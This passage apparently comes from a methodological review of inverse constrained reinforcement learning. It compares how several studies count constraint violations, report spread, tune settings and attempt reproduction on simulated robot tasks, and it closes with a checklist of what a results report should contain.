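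| Violations counted by | Step | Episode | Episode |
| Seeds | 10 | 5 | Not stated for this test |
| Spread shown | Standard error | Standard deviation | Learning curves |
| Policy algorithm | PPO with multiplier | PPO with multiplier | SAC with multiplier |
| Constraint network | One layer of 20 units | Three layers of 64 | Two layers of 64 |
| Constraint learning rate | 0.01 | Based on the 2021 work | 0.001 or 0.0001 |
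| Multiplier learning rate | 0.1 | Based on the 2021 work | 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 |

The difference in counting may explain part of the gap between the first two columns. If 40% of episodes cross the wall for 10 steps out of 1,000, only 0.4% of all steps are violations, which would look like zero on a graph. If the robot instead stays behind the wall for most of each of those episodes, around 30% of steps would be violations, and the two results would conflict. Neither study gives both counts, so the published numbers are not enough to tell which case applies.

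The spread is also hard to compare if some results are reported with standard deviations and others with standard errors. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. With ten seeds, a standard deviation of 24 points would appear as a band of about 8 points on either side of the mean.

The constraint networks differ in size, and the demonstrations differ because Liu and colleagues trained their own expert. The benchmark's reward includes a penalty for large motor commands, while Anwar and colleagues describe theirs as the distance covered. Any of these differences could affect the result. For example, a larger network can more closely fit chance differences between the expert's data and the policy's.

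Even the benchmark's own code has given inconsistent results. When Hugessen and colleagues ran MECL with the benchmark's implementation and settings for the retest with careless experts, its violation rate was near zero even when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. Worse demonstrations should not lower the rate from 40% to near zero. Part of the drop may come from their use of the interquartile mean or from scoring the last 50 test episodes of training. It may also be due to chance, since the 40% figure is uncertain.

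The SAC version is the closest of these works to a published attempt at reproduction, but it replaced the policy algorithm, so its failure doesn't count against the original. The search was also limited. Each setting ran for 3 million steps, compared with 5 million in the main experiments, and all the learning rates were at least ten times smaller than those in the 2021 work. (SAC updates its networks on a different schedule from PPO, so the old values might not have suited it either.)

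Kim and colleagues got a multiplier to work with SAC, and *ILCL* did too, by adding the expert's trajectories to the experience SAC learns from. Both methods give the policy direct access to the demonstrations, which the failed version did not. Giving the policy that access is the first thing to try if the same difficulty arises.

The 40% is therefore not good evidence that the 2021 result was wrong, though the method may still be unreliable. To find the cause, someone could run the 2021 code, count violations both ways, and then switch to the benchmark's demonstrations, reward and network one at a time. Running these four versions with ten seeds each would take 80 to 160 hours of computing, at the two to four hours per run that Liu and colleagues report. All three groups have published their code, and the repositories' issue pages are worth checking first because other users may already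 have reported the same problems.

### Settings chosen for each task

Good results may also depend on settings tuned separately for each robot. Anwar and colleagues used multiplier learning rates of 0.1 on the half-cheetah and 1.0 on the ant, with multiplier starting values of 1.0 and 0.1 respectively, and policy learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the constraint network's learning rate, choosing 0.001 for the pendulum and swimmer and 0.0001 for the other three robots. Their method needs less tuning, which is a practical advantage whatever the cause of its higher scores.

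Tuning inflates results if the same runs are used to choose a setting and to report its score. Suppose several settings are equally good and each has an average score with a standard error of 10 points. On average, the higher-scoring of two settings will appear about 6 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of six about 13 points better. Using new seeds for the final test removes this bias.

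A more serious problem arises if researchers choose settings based on violations of the true constraint, because they can't do this with human drivers, whose true constraint is unknown. A fairer procedure would tune on some robots and test on others, or choose settings by how well the policy matches demonstrations held back from training.

Giving every method the same settings, as Liu and colleagues did, can also be somewhat unfair, because settings that suit one method may work poorly for another. The 2021 algorithm has since appeared mostly as a baseline in papers that introduce a competing method, and it did badly in several of those comparisons, including the soft-constraint tests on carts. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a baseline, so a comparison is more convincing if both received the same number of tuning attempts.

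### What a report of results should contain

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* is a good model for the details of testing. It lists the training seeds for every experiment and the separate seeds for the test episodes. It also states that the test scenarios in one simulator come from the same pool as the training scenarios, which warns readers not to take the scores as evidence of generalisation. For ICRL, a complete report would include the following:

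- **Demonstrations:** their number and source, the share of trajectories and of steps that break the true constraint, and how the expert's reward compares with the best known policy that obeys it. If several experts contributed, the report should say whether they followed the same rule.
- **Task:** the exact reward, the true constraint, the inputs to the constraint network, and the amount of noise, including whether the expert faced it too.
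- **Reference policies:** scores for one policy that ignores the constraint and one trained with the true cost, using the same algorithm and training time as the method under test.
- **Violations and reward:** violations by step and by episode, and a definition of feasible reward.
- **Constraint error:** a direct comparison with the true constraint wherever it is known, since a good policy can hide a bad constraint.
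- **Seeds:** the result of every run, including failures, with a mean, an interquartile mean and an interval for each task. The worst run deserves a mention in the text.
- **Tuning:** all settings for each task, how many others the researchers tried, and which data and seeds they used to choose.
- **Baselines:** whose code they ran, what they changed, and how much tuning it received.
- **Software and hardware:** the exact version of the code and its libraries, the type of processor, and confirmation that the seed reaches every random number generator.
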